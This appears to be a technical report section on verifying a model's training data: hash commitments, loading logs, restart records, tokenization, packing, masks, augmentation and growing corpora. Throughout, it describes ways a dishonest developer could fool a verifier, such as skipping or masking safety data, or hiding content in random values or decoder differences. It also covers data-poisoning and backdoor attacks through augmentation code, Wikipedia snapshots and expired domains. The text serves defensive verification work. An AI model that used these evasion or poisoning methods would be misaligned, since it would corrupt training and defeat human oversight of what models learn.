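The product in storage order is 90. In the order 6, 1, 4, 3, 0, 7, 2, 5, the running product is 64, 78, 97, 65, 22, 76, 61 and finally 90 again. If the loader reads d4 twice and never reads d5, the final product is 15 instead of 90, so the verifier knows that something went wrong.

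Several machines can each compute part of the product. If one machine reads d6, d4, d0 and d2 and gets 10, and the other reads d1, d3, d7 and d5 and gets 9, multiplying the two results gives 90. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest combining hashes this way for distributed training, but have not yet worked out how to handle corrupted machines.

The result is 90 regardless of how the eight documents are grouped into batches. The order of the loader's requests doesn't change it either, because including the position in each hash only detects a disk that returns the wrong document for a requested position.

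Halfway through a pass, the running value is hard to interpret. After four documents it is 65, which the verifier can't compare with 90. There are 70 ways to choose four documents out of eight, and for half of 15 billion documents there are far too many to search. But a verifier who knows the planned order and has the individual hashes can compute the expected value at any point. If the loader logs the running value every 1,000 batches, the large run produces only about 230 kilobytes of values, and the verifier can detect a changed document within 1,000 batches.

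*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) adds hashes instead of multiplying them. It checks datasets and models as they enter the GPU's memory and keeps a separate running total for each organisation that supplied data. A shuffled batch may contain images from several suppliers, so Sentry sorts the hashes by supplier before adding them. If someone has tampered with one supplier's data, only that supplier's total will be wrong. But Sentry compares the totals with the signed values only after the last batch.

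Sentry's totals are 64 bytes long, which may be too short if an attacker can alter millions of documents, because there are efficient methods for finding large sets of hashes that add up to a chosen total.

### Loaded, delivered and trained-on samples

The numbers of samples loaded, delivered and trained on can differ. A sample is loaded when the loader has read it into protected memory, and delivered when the loader has handed it to the training program. It counts as trained on only if the resulting update is part of the final model's history.

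The samples a data loader reads differ from those it delivers to the training program because of prefetching, which means preparing batches before the program asks for them. Streaming, for example, has a *predownload* setting, listed in MosaicML's *Source code for streaming.base.dataset*. If eight workers each prefetch two batches, up to 16 batches containing pieces of about 270,000 documents may be waiting in memory when a run stops. A multiset hash that counts documents when the loader reads them, as in PAL\*M, would include all of these, although the model never received them.

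The samples the data loader delivers differ from those the model is trained on when the developer goes back to an earlier checkpoint. This happened with PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters that Google trained in 2022. Chowdhery and colleagues reported in *PaLM* (2022) that the loss jumped about 20 times during training. Each time, they restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the jump and skipped 200 to 500 batches, and the loss did not jump again at that point. They also trained on those batches from a different checkpoint and saw no jump. They concluded that the jumps came from particular combinations of data and weights, not from bad data alone.

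Suppose the same thing happens in the large run. The loss jumps at batch 50,100, and the developer stops the run after batch 50,200, when the loader has prefetched 16 more batches. The developer returns to the checkpoint saved after batch 50,000 and skips the next 300 batches.

| Planned batches | Loaded | Delivered | Trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50,000 | yes | yes | yes |
| 50,001 to 50,200 | yes | yes | no |
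| 50,201 to 50,216 | yes | no | no |
| 50,217 to 50,300 | no | no | no |
| from 50,301 | yes | yes | yes |

Update 50,001 uses planned batch 50,301, so the update number no longer matches the position in the plan. A verifier who computes batches from only the seed and the update number will get the wrong documents for the rest of the run. Each batch record therefore needs both the update number and the position in the plan.

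Skipping also gives a dishonest developer some control over the data. If it can skip any number of batches from 200 to 500 on each of 20 occasions, there are about 2¹⁶⁵ combinations, far more than the 2³² seeds in the protocol of Choi and colleagues. Each choice only determines which documents the model misses, but a developer could use this to leave out safety training data that it had promised to include. The developer can avoid suspicion by putting a fixed rule in the measured code, such as skipping exactly 300 batches whenever the loss rises above a set limit.

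### Restart records and checkpoints

Without precautions, even an ordinary crash can disturb the data order. According to MaxText's *Grain pipeline*, a loader that restarts with the same seed begins again with the first batch, so the model may train on early data twice. A new seed changes the order and makes it hard to track which data the model has already seen. Grain solves this by saving the loader's position in a small file with each checkpoint.

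That file is on the developer's disk. Changing the position from 50,000 to 50,300 would skip 300 batches, and the loader would continue as if nothing had happened. The attested code should therefore treat the file as part of the checkpoint and log a hash of the whole checkpoint when it saves it. After a crash, it can compare the files on disk with this hash before it resumes. Besides the checkpoint's hash and the last head before the interruption, the restart record should then contain

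- the number of the last batch record before that checkpoint
- the next update number and the next position in the plan
- the number of skipped batches and the reason for skipping them.

Suppose the training program saves a checkpoint after record 2 in the small corpus and crashes after record 3. Record 4 is the restart record, and records 5 and 6 cover the third and fourth batches. To find the data behind the final model, the verifier works backwards from record 6 through record 5 to the restart record, which leads to the checkpoint after record 2 and then to records 2 and 1. The final model was trained on the batches in records 1, 2, 5 and 6, but not on the one in record 3.

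The restart record needs the checkpoint's hash because a step number would fit any model that had completed two updates, including one that the developer had secretly trained on medical records. Akgül and colleagues link models and batches at every step with the formula

*h*ₜ₊₁ = H(*h*ₜ ‖ H(Δₜ) ‖ *η*ₜ ‖ metaₜ)

where *h*ₜ is the model's hash before the step, Δₜ is the update, *η*ₜ is the learning rate, and metaₜ includes a commitment to the batch. If a run splits into two branches, their hashes agree up to the split and differ afterwards. The paper also defines *h*ₜ as a direct hash of the weights, which gives a different value. For a released model, the verifier needs the direct hash, because it can compute that from the weights without knowing all the updates.

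### Open models with a known batch order

For a few open models, anyone can find out which data was in each batch. One example is Pythia, a set of language models of different sizes from the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI published the exact data order along with the checkpoints, according to Choi and colleagues, who used three of the models in their experiments.

Researchers have to compute OLMo's data order. OLMo-core's *Datasets and Data loading* describes a loader that reads pre-tokenized files and can turn them into fixed-length sequences. A researcher can compute the shuffled order with the method in MaxText, given the same files in the same order, the seed, the epoch and the same random number generator. To reconstruct the batches of an actual run, the researcher also needs to know the batch size and any restarts or skipped batches.

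A published data order is only the developer's account, since no hardware signed it during training. But if the data and checkpoints are also public, researchers can build a hash tree and a loading log for a finished run, alter some batches, and test whether a verifier would detect the changes.

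## Tokenization, packing and augmentation

A verifier who knows the batch order knows which documents the loader should have read, but the model receives integers or pixel values that a transform has made from those documents. The transform may drop part of a document, rearrange it or add to it, so a valid inclusion proof does not establish what reached the model.

### Committing to text, tokens or both

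The developer can build its hash tree over the raw text, the token arrays, or both. The choice determines what a newspaper can check using only its own copy of an article.

| The root covers | The newspaper can check | The newspaper cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Whether this exact text is in the corpus | Which tokens the model received |
| Token arrays | Whether this exact array is in the corpus, if it has the tokenizer | Whether the text is there as a different array |
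| Both, joined by attested code | Whether the text is in the corpus, and which tokens came from it | Whether an altered copy is there |

A Merkle root over raw text is the easiest for outsiders to use, because a newspaper, for example, can hash its own file without software from the developer. But if the developer tokenizes the corpus before the run, the loader reads only the token files, so the root covers text that the training machines never read.

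A root over token arrays covers the files that the loader actually reads. At four bytes per token, the arrays for the large run take up 60 terabytes, as much as the text. The newspaper now needs the tokenizer, which the developer may want to keep secret. Even with the tokenizer, the newspaper can be misled, because the same text can have several token arrays. For example, "newspaper" may be a single token or "news" followed by "paper". A developer could store an article in an unusual tokenization and give the newspaper a valid exclusion proof for the usual one. An auditor who opens leaves at random doesn't have this problem, since both arrays decode to the same text.

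Attested preprocessing can join the two kinds of commitment. Chantasantitam and colleagues define a proof of preprocessing for an input dataset *D* and an output dataset *D*′:

claim: *D*′ = PreProc(*D*)

evidence: hash(*D*), hash(*D*′)

A program in the TEE runs the preprocessing and includes hash(*D*) and hash(*D*′) in its signed attestation report, along with the launch measurement of the code that ran. If the report on the training run also contains hash(*D*′), a verifier who has read the preprocessing code can trace the training data back to *D* without seeing either dataset.

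The paper's definition for preprocessing does not include a hash of the tokenizer, although its definitions for training and fine-tuning do. If the program loads its vocabulary from the developer's disk, the developer could swap the integers for "safe" and "unsafe" in the vocabulary file without changing the launch measurement. The verifier should therefore require the tokenizer's hash in the preprocessing report too, and check that it matches the one in the training report.

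The proof also covers only whole datasets, so the newspaper can't use it to trace a single article. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree for programs that need only part of a dataset. Their binding proof can link the tree's root to a multiset hash. To make individual documents traceable, the preprocessing program could add H(tokens) to each leaf, next to H(text). The newspaper would look up its article by H(text), and the loader would check the token array it reads against H(tokens) in the same leaf.

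Real pipelines have many steps before tokenization. Guo and colleagues produce a signed record for each step, with hashes of its input, code and output. The output of one step is the input of the next, so the records form a graph, and an auditor can see whether someone skipped a step that should have removed personal information. Spoczynski and colleagues also want verifiers to be able to detect missing or out-of-order stages.

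### Why a text may not match its tokens

Developers usually clean a corpus before they tokenize it. *LAMB* (2026), which presents a Latin language model, describes a typical procedure. The developers normalized Unicode and white space, stripped control characters, and removed duplicate paragraphs. Filtering removed 10 million samples, and a later global deduplication removed another 18 million sequences.

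A scholar with a digital edition of a Latin text could repeat the normalization if given the exact rules, but not the global deduplication, because what that removes depends on everything else in the collection.

Deduplication can also make an exclusion proof misleading. Suppose three websites reprint the newspaper's article, each with its own header, and the developer keeps only one of the reprints. The exclusion proof for the newspaper's original is then valid, but the model still trains on the article. To reveal this, the developer can commit to the collection both before and after deduplication, and have an attested program record which copy it kept for each document it removed. The newspaper could then find its original in the earlier tree and use the record to find the reprint. It couldn't do this if the developer cleaned the data before making any commitment.

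Tokenizers change between versions. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model's tokenizer has tokens that combine punctuation with line breaks, which its predecessor lacked. An auditor who uses the old tokenizer on unchanged text will get a different token array and a different hash.

DeepSeek also found that the combined tokens could bias the model when a prompt doesn't end with a line break, so it randomly splits some of them during training. If an article contains 40 combined tokens and the loader may split any of them, the article has 2⁴⁰ possible token arrays, about 1.1 trillion, which is more than the newspaper can realistically hash. The developer should therefore commit to the standard tokenization and treat the splitting as a random transform that the verifier can repeat from a seed.

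DeepSeek-V3's training data also includes rearranged documents, which teach the model to fill in missing text. The developers split each one into a beginning, middle and end, and place the middle last, with markers between the parts. A 1,000-token document cut after tokens 300 and 600 becomes tokens 1 to 300, then 601 to 1,000, then 301 to 600. A verifier needs both cut points to reproduce the array.

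Searching for short passages still works fairly well after such a rearrangement. The document has 969 passages of 32 consecutive tokens, the length used in Liu and Sharma's sample code. Each of the two cuts breaks 31 of them, so 907 would still match. Randomly splitting tokens breaks more matches, because a single split changes every passage that contains that token.

### Packing three documents into one sequence

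Suppose documents A, B and C have 3,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens, including a marker at the end of each. A and B take up 5,500 tokens of an 8,192-token sequence, which leaves room for 2,692 tokens of C. The other 1,308 go into the next sequence. The log needs a start and an end for each piece, where positions count from zero and the end is the first token not included:

| Sequence | Document | Start | End |
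|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | B | 0 | 2,500 |
| 1 | C | 0 | 2,692 |
| 2 | C | 2,692 | 4,000 |

If the log listed only "A, B, C" for sequence 1, a verifier could not tell whether the model received all of C. A loader that truncates documents might discard the last 1,308 tokens, nearly a third of C, and the log would look the same.

To check the first piece of C, the verifier has to tokenize the whole document and then cut the token array. Tokenizing only the first part of the text could give different tokens near the cut, because the way a tokenizer splits text depends on the characters that follow.

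The large run has about 16.8 billion pieces, since nearly every sequence boundary cuts a document in two. Each reference uses eight bytes for the document's position and four each for the start and end, so the references total about 270 gigabytes, compared with 120 gigabytes for the document positions alone. The developer can leave out the starts and ends if the loader always joins documents without gaps and the verifier knows their lengths.

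The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes split-shuffle packing, which cuts long documents at random boundaries that change every epoch, then scatters the pieces with a global shuffle. A sentence cut in one epoch may therefore be whole in the next. The boundaries are deterministic, so a verifier with the code and the random settings can recompute them. Beam's loader also selects whole documents before splitting them, which makes it easier to check how often it used each document.

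Packing can also change what a commitment refers to. Chantasantitam and colleagues tokenized BookCorpus, a collection of books, and joined the text into sequences of 1,024 tokens. The multiset hash of their training run therefore commits to these sequences, not the original texts. Tracing a particular text requires a map from texts to sequences, which the attested preprocessing program could produce.

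These complications are smaller in later training stages with very long sequences. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), a study of how training corpora mark document boundaries, describes a stage with 65,536-token sequences, where one sequence can hold an entire work.

### Loss masks and attention masks

Even when a log correctly shows that all of a document's tokens were in a batch, the model may not have learned to predict them. Training code can use a loss mask, which excludes chosen tokens from the prediction error that training reduces. For one sequence, the loss is

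L = −Σ *w*ᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *c*₁, …, *c*ᵢ₋₁)

where the *c* values are the input tokens, *y*ᵢ is the token the model should predict at position *i*, and *w*ᵢ is 0 for a masked token and 1 otherwise. Normally *y*ᵢ is the same token as *c*ᵢ.

Masks can greatly affect what a model memorizes. In *Surprise Masking*, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model with 20 billion parameters on 11,250 programming chats, including 10,000 whose answers contained one of 100 invented private values, such as account IDs. They then gave the model roughly the first three quarters of each value and sampled 128 continuations. Without masking, they approximately recovered 66.3% of the values.

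One method masks short passages that another language model finds surprising, and at its strongest setting it reduced recovery to 2.3%. Masking the same number of tokens at random left recovery between 66% and 80%. All of these runs would look the same in a log that records only sample references, because they use the same chats.

But a masked token can still affect the model, because it remains in the input when the model predicts later tokens. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of tokens as targets and as context separately. They trained a GPT-2 model on 9 billion tokens, with about 10% of them replaced by wrong tokens that served only as targets, only as context, or as both. Some were random, and others were plausible words chosen by a small language model.

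The plausible words did less harm than the random tokens when they were targets, but more when they were context. Masking the loss at exactly the corrupted positions did not reduce the harm from the plausible words, while marking those positions in the input reduced it by about 40%. So a developer can't claim that a stolen medical record had no influence just because the loss on it was masked.

Attention masks determine how far this influence reaches. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) explains that under ordinary causal masking, each token can draw on everything earlier in the sequence, including previous documents. A document-level attention mask restricts each token to its own document. In the packing example, the two masks can be combined in four ways:

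| Loss on B | C can draw on B | What B contributes to the update |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model learns to predict B and to use it when predicting C |
| Yes | No | The model learns to predict B |
| No | Yes | The model learns to use B when predicting C |
| No | No | Nothing, in a standard language model |

The last row has the same effect as giving B a weight of zero, so a dishonest developer could use it to keep promised safety documents in the log without training on them.

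According to *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, Meta reported that document-level masks had little effect in standard pretraining of Llama 3 but were important for continued training on very long sequences. DeepSeek trained V3 without document-level masks. Beam uses them, restarts the position numbers at each document, and masks the loss on the first token of each new document. Without such masks, the order of A, B and C within a sequence affects what the model learns, so the log has to preserve it.

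The targets need checking too. The experiments by Yuan and colleagues depended on giving the model different input and target tokens, and a developer could do the same to deceive a verifier. With licensed books as the input and medical records as the targets, the model could learn to produce the records, while a hash of the input tokens would match the books perfectly. The hash of a delivered batch should therefore cover everything that enters the loss:

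batch hash = H(inputs ‖ targets ‖ loss weights ‖ document boundaries ‖ position numbers)

For this to work, the loader has to create the mask, or the trainer has to do so in measured code. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, describes moving the masking into data loading to save time. The model was trained with the Goldfish loss, which masks a fraction of the tokens so that the model can't learn long passages word for word. The loss chooses these tokens with a deterministic hash of the preceding text, as Tyagi and colleagues explain, so a verifier can recompute the mask from the tokens.

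Surprise masking is harder to check because the verifier has to run the second language model. A small numerical difference could push a passage across the threshold and change the mask. It is therefore safer to keep the mask itself, which takes one bit per token, or about 1.9 terabytes for the large run. The developer can store the mask privately and put only its hash in the log.

Some filters change the input as well as the loss. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares masking the loss on unwanted tokens with replacing them by a special "hidden" token. Replacement removes the unwanted text completely but makes the surrounding text less coherent. It also means that a verifier who tokenizes the original document will get the wrong hash unless the developer discloses which tokens the filter replaced.

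### Random crops and paraphrases

Image models commonly train on altered versions of each image, a practice called augmentation. A loader might crop the image at a random position or flip it. The model's input is then

input = *T*(*x*, *r*)

where *x* is the stored sample, *T* is the transform and *r* is the random value that determines what the transform does. DeepSeek's token splitting fits the same formula, with *r* deciding which tokens to split.

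The Merkle root fixes only the stored sample *x*. If the developer can change the transformation *T*, it can turn a committed image into anything. In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors in image models through malicious augmentation code alone, without altering the stored dataset. The verifier therefore needs the measured code to include *T* and the outside libraries it calls.

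Measuring *T* is not enough if the developer can choose *r*. Consider a transform that combines *x* and *r* bit by bit with the exclusive-or operation, *T*(*x*, *r*) = *x* ⊕ *r*. For any content *y* of the same length, the developer can set *r* = *x* ⊕ *y*, and then

*T*(*x*, *r*) = *x* ⊕ *x* ⊕ *y* = *y*

If a transform replaces a licensed image with a stolen one, the model trains on the stolen image even though the log correctly lists the licensed one as the source. Nobody would use this transform for augmentation, but one that adds unrestricted random noise to an image would give the developer nearly the same freedom to substitute images.

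The danger depends on how many outputs *r* can select. If *r* has *b* bits, *T*(*x*, *r*) can take at most 2*ᵇ* values for a given sample, so the choice of *r* can carry at most *b* bits of information. A 224 × 224 crop of a 256 × 256 pixel image can start at 33 × 33 positions. With an optional flip, this gives 2,178 outputs, or about 11 bits.

A developer who chooses the crops still can't add a pixel that isn't in the original. It can only leave things out, for example by choosing crops of street scenes that exclude the pedestrians at the edge. To prevent even this, the loader can derive the random value from a seed *s* that neither side controls:

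*r* = H(*s* ‖ epoch ‖ position of the sample in the tree)

This value does not depend on which worker process or machine handles the sample, so the verifier can recompute it on different hardware. If the loader makes several versions of an image in one epoch, the hash input must also include a version number.

Suppose instead that *T* is a language model that paraphrases each document, and *r* determines its random choices. If the model has on average two equally likely options for each token, a 1,000-token paraphrase has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. A developer who controls *r* could then encode about 125 bytes in each paraphrase, or about 1.9 terabytes across 15 billion documents.

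Deriving *r* from a fixed seed prevents this, but content can still come from *T* itself, as with distillation. For example, a rewriting model trained on medical records could add facts from those records while paraphrasing licensed books. A measurement that covers the model's weights would identify the model but not its training data.

The verifier should therefore treat paraphrases as a new data source. Each paraphrase needs its own leaf, which identifies the original document and contains a hash of the model that rewrote it. The verifier also needs evidence about that model's training data. This is straightforward if the developer generates all the paraphrases before the run, but not if it generates them during training. Yuan and colleagues note that developers increasingly combine filtered web pages with text generated by language models, so the problem is no longer unusual.

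### Repeated random numbers and differing decoders

Augmentation can also go wrong by accident. In 2021, users of PyTorch drew attention to a bug in how its data loader worked with NumPy, a numerical computing library. On Linux, PyTorch by default starts its worker processes as copies of the main program, and each copy had the same NumPy random state. Augmentation code that used NumPy's random numbers therefore got the same numbers in every worker.

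In earlier versions of PyTorch, each data-loading worker started as a copy of the main program, with the same NumPy random state. With four workers, the first four batches would all use the same list of crops. PyTorch made new copies for the next epoch, so the same numbers came up again unless something had changed the main program's random state. Training ran without an error message, but with less variety than the developer intended. Later versions of PyTorch give NumPy a separate seed in each worker.

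Anyone who compared the workers would have seen the repetition if the log had contained the random values used for each sample. Logging only the run's seed would not have revealed this fault, and logging only output hashes would not have helped much, because different images give different hashes even with the same crop.

With both the seed and the output hash recorded, a verifier could have detected the fault, but only by computing the expected values independently, for example with the formula above. Re-running the developer's loader with the same number of workers would have repeated the fault and produced matching hashes.

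Image decoders cause a different kind of discrepancy. The JPEG standard does not require every decoder to produce exactly the same bits (*Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking*, 2019). A JPEG file stores an image as frequency values, which the decoder converts to pixels with the inverse discrete cosine transform. *SysNoise* (2023) found that the common programs OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg give different pixel values for the same file, partly because some use a faster, less exact version of this transform.

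Hardware can also affect how images are decoded. In TensorFlow, the choice between a fast and an accurate decoding method depends on the system, according to *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?* (2018). Some hardware decoders output a colour format called YUV, which *SysNoise* reports is difficult to convert to exactly the RGB values that a direct decoder would give. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) found that model accuracy usually fell when the decoder used after training differed from the one used during training.

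*Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders* (2026) compared the speed of JPEG decoders on four processors and found that the fastest one depended on the processor and the images. A developer with several kinds of machine might therefore use several decoders in one run. The same image with the same crop could then have different pixel values depending on which machine loaded it.

Image decoding uses no random numbers, so a verifier can't detect a difference in decoding from the seed. Detecting it takes an output hash, and the verifier must also know the crop and decode the file itself. A mismatched hash doesn't distinguish a rounding difference in one pixel from a replaced image. The loader can narrow down the cause by logging one hash of the decoded image and another of the augmented result. If only the second hash fails to match, the difference arose after decoding.

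The point at which a system computes its hash also matters. Gan and Ghodsi have the data provider hash an image's pixel values before encoding it for storage, and Sentry checks the decoded pixels before cropping or resizing. If the provider then stores the image as a JPEG, compression changes the pixels and the check fails. The provider must therefore either use lossless storage or hash the pixels after decoding and name the exact decoder. Hashing the JPEG file avoids this problem but doesn't fix the pixel values, which can depend on the decoder.

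If the verifier instead asks for the pixels and accepts small differences, a dishonest developer could hide data in those differences. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and if each may be off by one in either direction, the differences can carry about 30 kilobytes per image. It is safer to put a software decoder in the measured code and use the same version on every machine, even if a hardware decoder would be faster.

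A shared decoder also determines which files the loader can read. One test in the speed comparison excluded 276 files because not every decoder accepted them. In a training run, changing the decoder could remove such images from the batches while they remained in the committed corpus. A hash of the delivered pixels would not reveal the omission, so the loader has to log the position of every file it fails to decode.

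## Corpora that grow or change during training

The checks described so far assume that the corpus is complete before the run starts. Xu and colleagues, for example, compute their dataset root once, at initialisation. This assumption is often unrealistic for a 90-day run. New web pages and newly licensed text arrive, people ask the developer to delete their records, the developer generates extra exercises using another model, and the developer may decide that the model being trained needs more mathematics.

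Committing to a corpus is difficult if some of its documents don't exist yet when the developer publishes the root. Reading a finished corpus over a network doesn't cause this difficulty, because the loader checks each document after it arrives, whether it came from a local disk or a remote storage service.

The developer could publish a new root after every change, but a verifier can't tell from two roots alone what changed between them. A root published in April is 32 bytes whether the developer has added a thousand documents since the March root or replaced all 15 billion.

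### Growing the tree from four documents to eight

The public logs of Certificate Transparency have the same problem, because they constantly receive new website certificates. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies almost the same growing tree as Crosby and Wallach's. Its consistency proof, like Crosby and Wallach's incremental proof, shows that a later tree begins with exactly the leaves of an earlier one. RFC 9162 replaces the original specification, RFC 6962.

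Suppose the small corpus contains only d0 to d3 when the run starts. Its root is

R₄ = h0123 = H(h01 ‖ h23)

When d4 to d7 arrive, the root becomes

R₈ = H(h0123 ‖ h4567)

The consistency proof is the single hash h4567. The verifier already has R₄, so it hashes R₄ and h4567 together and checks that the result equals R₈. If the developer had changed d1 in the meantime, the root of the new tree's left half would differ from R₄, and the developer would need a hash collision to pass the check.

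The proof is this short because four leaves fill a complete half of the new tree. Proving growth from six documents to eight takes three hashes: h0123, h45 and h67. The verifier computes the old root, H(h0123 ‖ h45), from the first two and the new root from all three. In general, a proof contains at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes for *n* leaves, which is 35 hashes or 1,120 bytes for 15 billion documents.

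Old documents keep their positions, so references in the loading log stay valid. But the documents' inclusion proofs get longer. Under R₄, the proof for d2 consists of h3 and h01, but under R₈ it also needs h4567. The loader therefore has to update its stored copy of the tree's upper levels whenever it accepts a new root.

Exclusion proofs require a sorted tree, so the developer has to build a separate sorted tree for each addition. If the 15 billion documents arrived in 90 equal daily additions, the newspaper would need 90 exclusion proofs of up to 1,792 bytes each, about 160 kilobytes in all.

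Laurie and colleagues warn that a misbehaving log can give clients inconsistent versions of its contents, so verifiers need to compare the corpus roots they receive with one another, as they do with the heads of a loading log.

### A waiting period between commitment and use

A consistency proof doesn't restrict when the developer adds a document. The developer could write a document tailored to the model's current weights, publish the new root and train on the document within seconds, before anyone else had time to have it scanned.

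A minimum delay prevents this. If the delay is one day, the loader may use a document only when a root that covers it reached the verifier at least a day earlier. The developer may control the loader's clock, so the verifier should do the timing:

1. The developer adds the new documents and sends the verifier the new root, the number of leaves and a consistency proof.
2. The verifier checks the proof and notes the time.
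3. A day later, the verifier signs a release that names the root and contains a new random number.
4. The loader checks the signature and the consistency proof, records the release in its log and starts using the new documents.

The loader can enforce the rule with one comparison because positions follow the order of arrival. If the verifier has released four leaves, the loader rejects position 4 and everything after it. If the verifier is unreachable for a few hours, training can continue on the documents already released.

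Certificate Transparency also has a fixed period, the Maximum Merge Delay, but uses it the other way round. A log signs a promise to include a certificate in its tree and must then do so within that period.

The developer could still defeat the waiting period by committing to millions of spare documents and later picking whichever suit the model. To prevent this, the loader should compute a new seed for each addition from the addition's Merkle root, the configuration and the random number in the verifier's release, as it did for the original corpus. The measured code should then use every document in the addition or use this seed to select among them.

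The reference run makes about 9,900 updates a day, so a one-day delay means the developer committed to each document at least that many updates before using it. This is weaker evidence than a root published before the run.

| Claim about a document | Root before the run | One-day delay | Root at the moment of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer fixed the text before training on it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
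| The verifier had time to have it scanned | Yes | Yes, if the scan takes less than a day | No |
| The developer didn't know the exact weights it would meet | Yes | Yes | No |
| The developer chose it without watching this run | Yes | No | No |
| It contains nothing first published during the run | Yes | No | No |

The row on weights concerns the attacks Choi and colleagues describe, in which a developer builds documents to push the model towards a target. A delay makes these attacks harder, but it probably helps less near the end of a run, when the learning rate is usually low and the weights change little from day to day.

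If researchers publish a new exam for language models halfway through a training run, a Merkle root from before the run shows that a fixed corpus doesn't contain it. A growing corpus could contain the exam by the next day, and the model could be training on it the day after, so the researchers would need an exclusion proof for every later addition.

How long the delay should be depends on how quickly people find bad data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied this for Wikipedia, which many developers use for training. Wikipedia publishes snapshots on a fixed schedule and copies its articles in a fixed order, so the researchers could predict when a given article would be copied, in most cases to within about 30 minutes. An attacker could vandalise the article just before then, and the snapshot would keep the vandalised text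 even if an editor repaired the article an hour later.

The researchers estimated from past edits, without making any themselves, that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The estimates do not account for rate limits and bans, which would stop most attempts on that scale.

Holding a snapshot back and applying later repairs from trusted editors helps against vandalism, whereas content hashes alone would commit to the vandalised text like any other. According to Carlini and colleagues, lengthening the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that editors reverse from 50% to 90%. A day is therefore a reasonable minimum for text that many people read and correct. The delay achieves little for documents that only the developer sees, unless an attested scanner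 reads them during that time.

### Changing the mixture

A developer can also change the training mix without adding documents. If the developer doubles the share of mathematics after batch 500,000, the root and all inclusion proofs remain valid, but the planned order no longer matches the data loaded after that point.

The loader should therefore log the new shares, the first update they affect and its current position in each source. The developer can send new shares to the verifier a day in advance, as it does with new documents. If a program adjusts the shares automatically, for example in response to the model's errors, that program should be part of the measured code, and the log should include the values the program used.

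When a developer changes the sampling shares during training, the log has to record whether the loader kept or reset its counts, because the shares alone don't determine the order in which it draws from the sources. For example, some loaders, including Megatron's, always pick the source furthest below its target share. With shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, such a loader delivers 500, 250 and 250 sequences from sources 0, 1 and 2 in its first 1,000. If the developer then changes the shares to 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 and the loader keeps its old counts, source 1 is 250 sequences behind its new target. The next 333 or so sequences all come from source 1, and source 0 supplies nothing until about sequence 2,000. If the loader resets its counts, it follows the new shares immediately.

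### Datasets distributed as web addresses

Some datasets change even though their published files don't. Large image datasets are often published as lists of web addresses and captions, because the images take up too much storage or may be private or under copyright. Each user downloads the images separately. A Merkle root over such a list fixes the addresses but not the images. LAION-5B, a list of about five billion images, came with hashes, but Carlini and colleagues point out that these covered only the text of the address and caption.

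An attacker can exploit this by buying expired domains, because whoever buys one decides what its old addresses return. The researchers looked up the domains in ten datasets and counted the images on expired domains that were for sale. For 60 US dollars, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. On the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than 1,000 dollars to buy.

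To find out whether anyone still used these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset, logged the requests, and answered each with an error. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's addresses on the purchased domains. By this measure, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

They also tested the effect on a model by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M while keeping the captions. The model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen image in 60% of attempts. When the aim was to make a safety filter flag an image as indecent, the attack worked more than 90% of the time. The researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack.

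Their defence is to publish a SHA-256 hash of each image with its address and discard any download that doesn't match. Several maintainers have since added such hashes. This stops the attack, but it also discards images that changed for harmless reasons, such as a website recompressing its pictures. The researchers had the original 2018 version of the Conceptual Captions dataset, which contains 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online but only 1.1 million had the same hash, so a strict check would have left only a third of the dataset. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more images, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes.

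Later downloads confirm that links in such lists stop working over time. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* reported in 2023 that about 10% of the LAION-5B links tested were dead. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, found that 21.4% of links failed in an April 2025 download of CommonPool, an image dataset with 12.8 billion entries. Missing access permissions caused about a fifth of those failures.

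The download settings also affect which images a user gets. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a crawl from a related list that had processed 372 million addresses by April 2026. The crawl fetched a file from 76.1% of them but kept images from only 39.6%, mostly because it rejected small pictures. CommonPool's download program blurs faces unless the user turns this off, according to Hong and colleagues. Two honest developers who use the same list can therefore end up with different image data.

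*Theia* (2026) describes a downloader built to deliver exactly 100,000 intact images despite dead links, so the images it collects may not be the ones at the first 100,000 addresses on the list. It also guards against saving error pages as images.

Text also changes over time. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) processed 26 crawls of German academic websites from 2012 to 2025. Only 32% of the distinct web page texts appeared in more than one crawl, compared with 58% of the PDF texts. Some of the missing pages were probably still online, since each crawl reached only about half of the crawlable pages. The dataset links different versions of the text at the same address and identifies each version by the first 128 bits of its SHA-256 hash. This is enough to detect accidental changes, but a dishonest developer could find a collision in about 2⁶⁴ computations, which is within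 reach of a large company. A commitment should therefore use the full hash.

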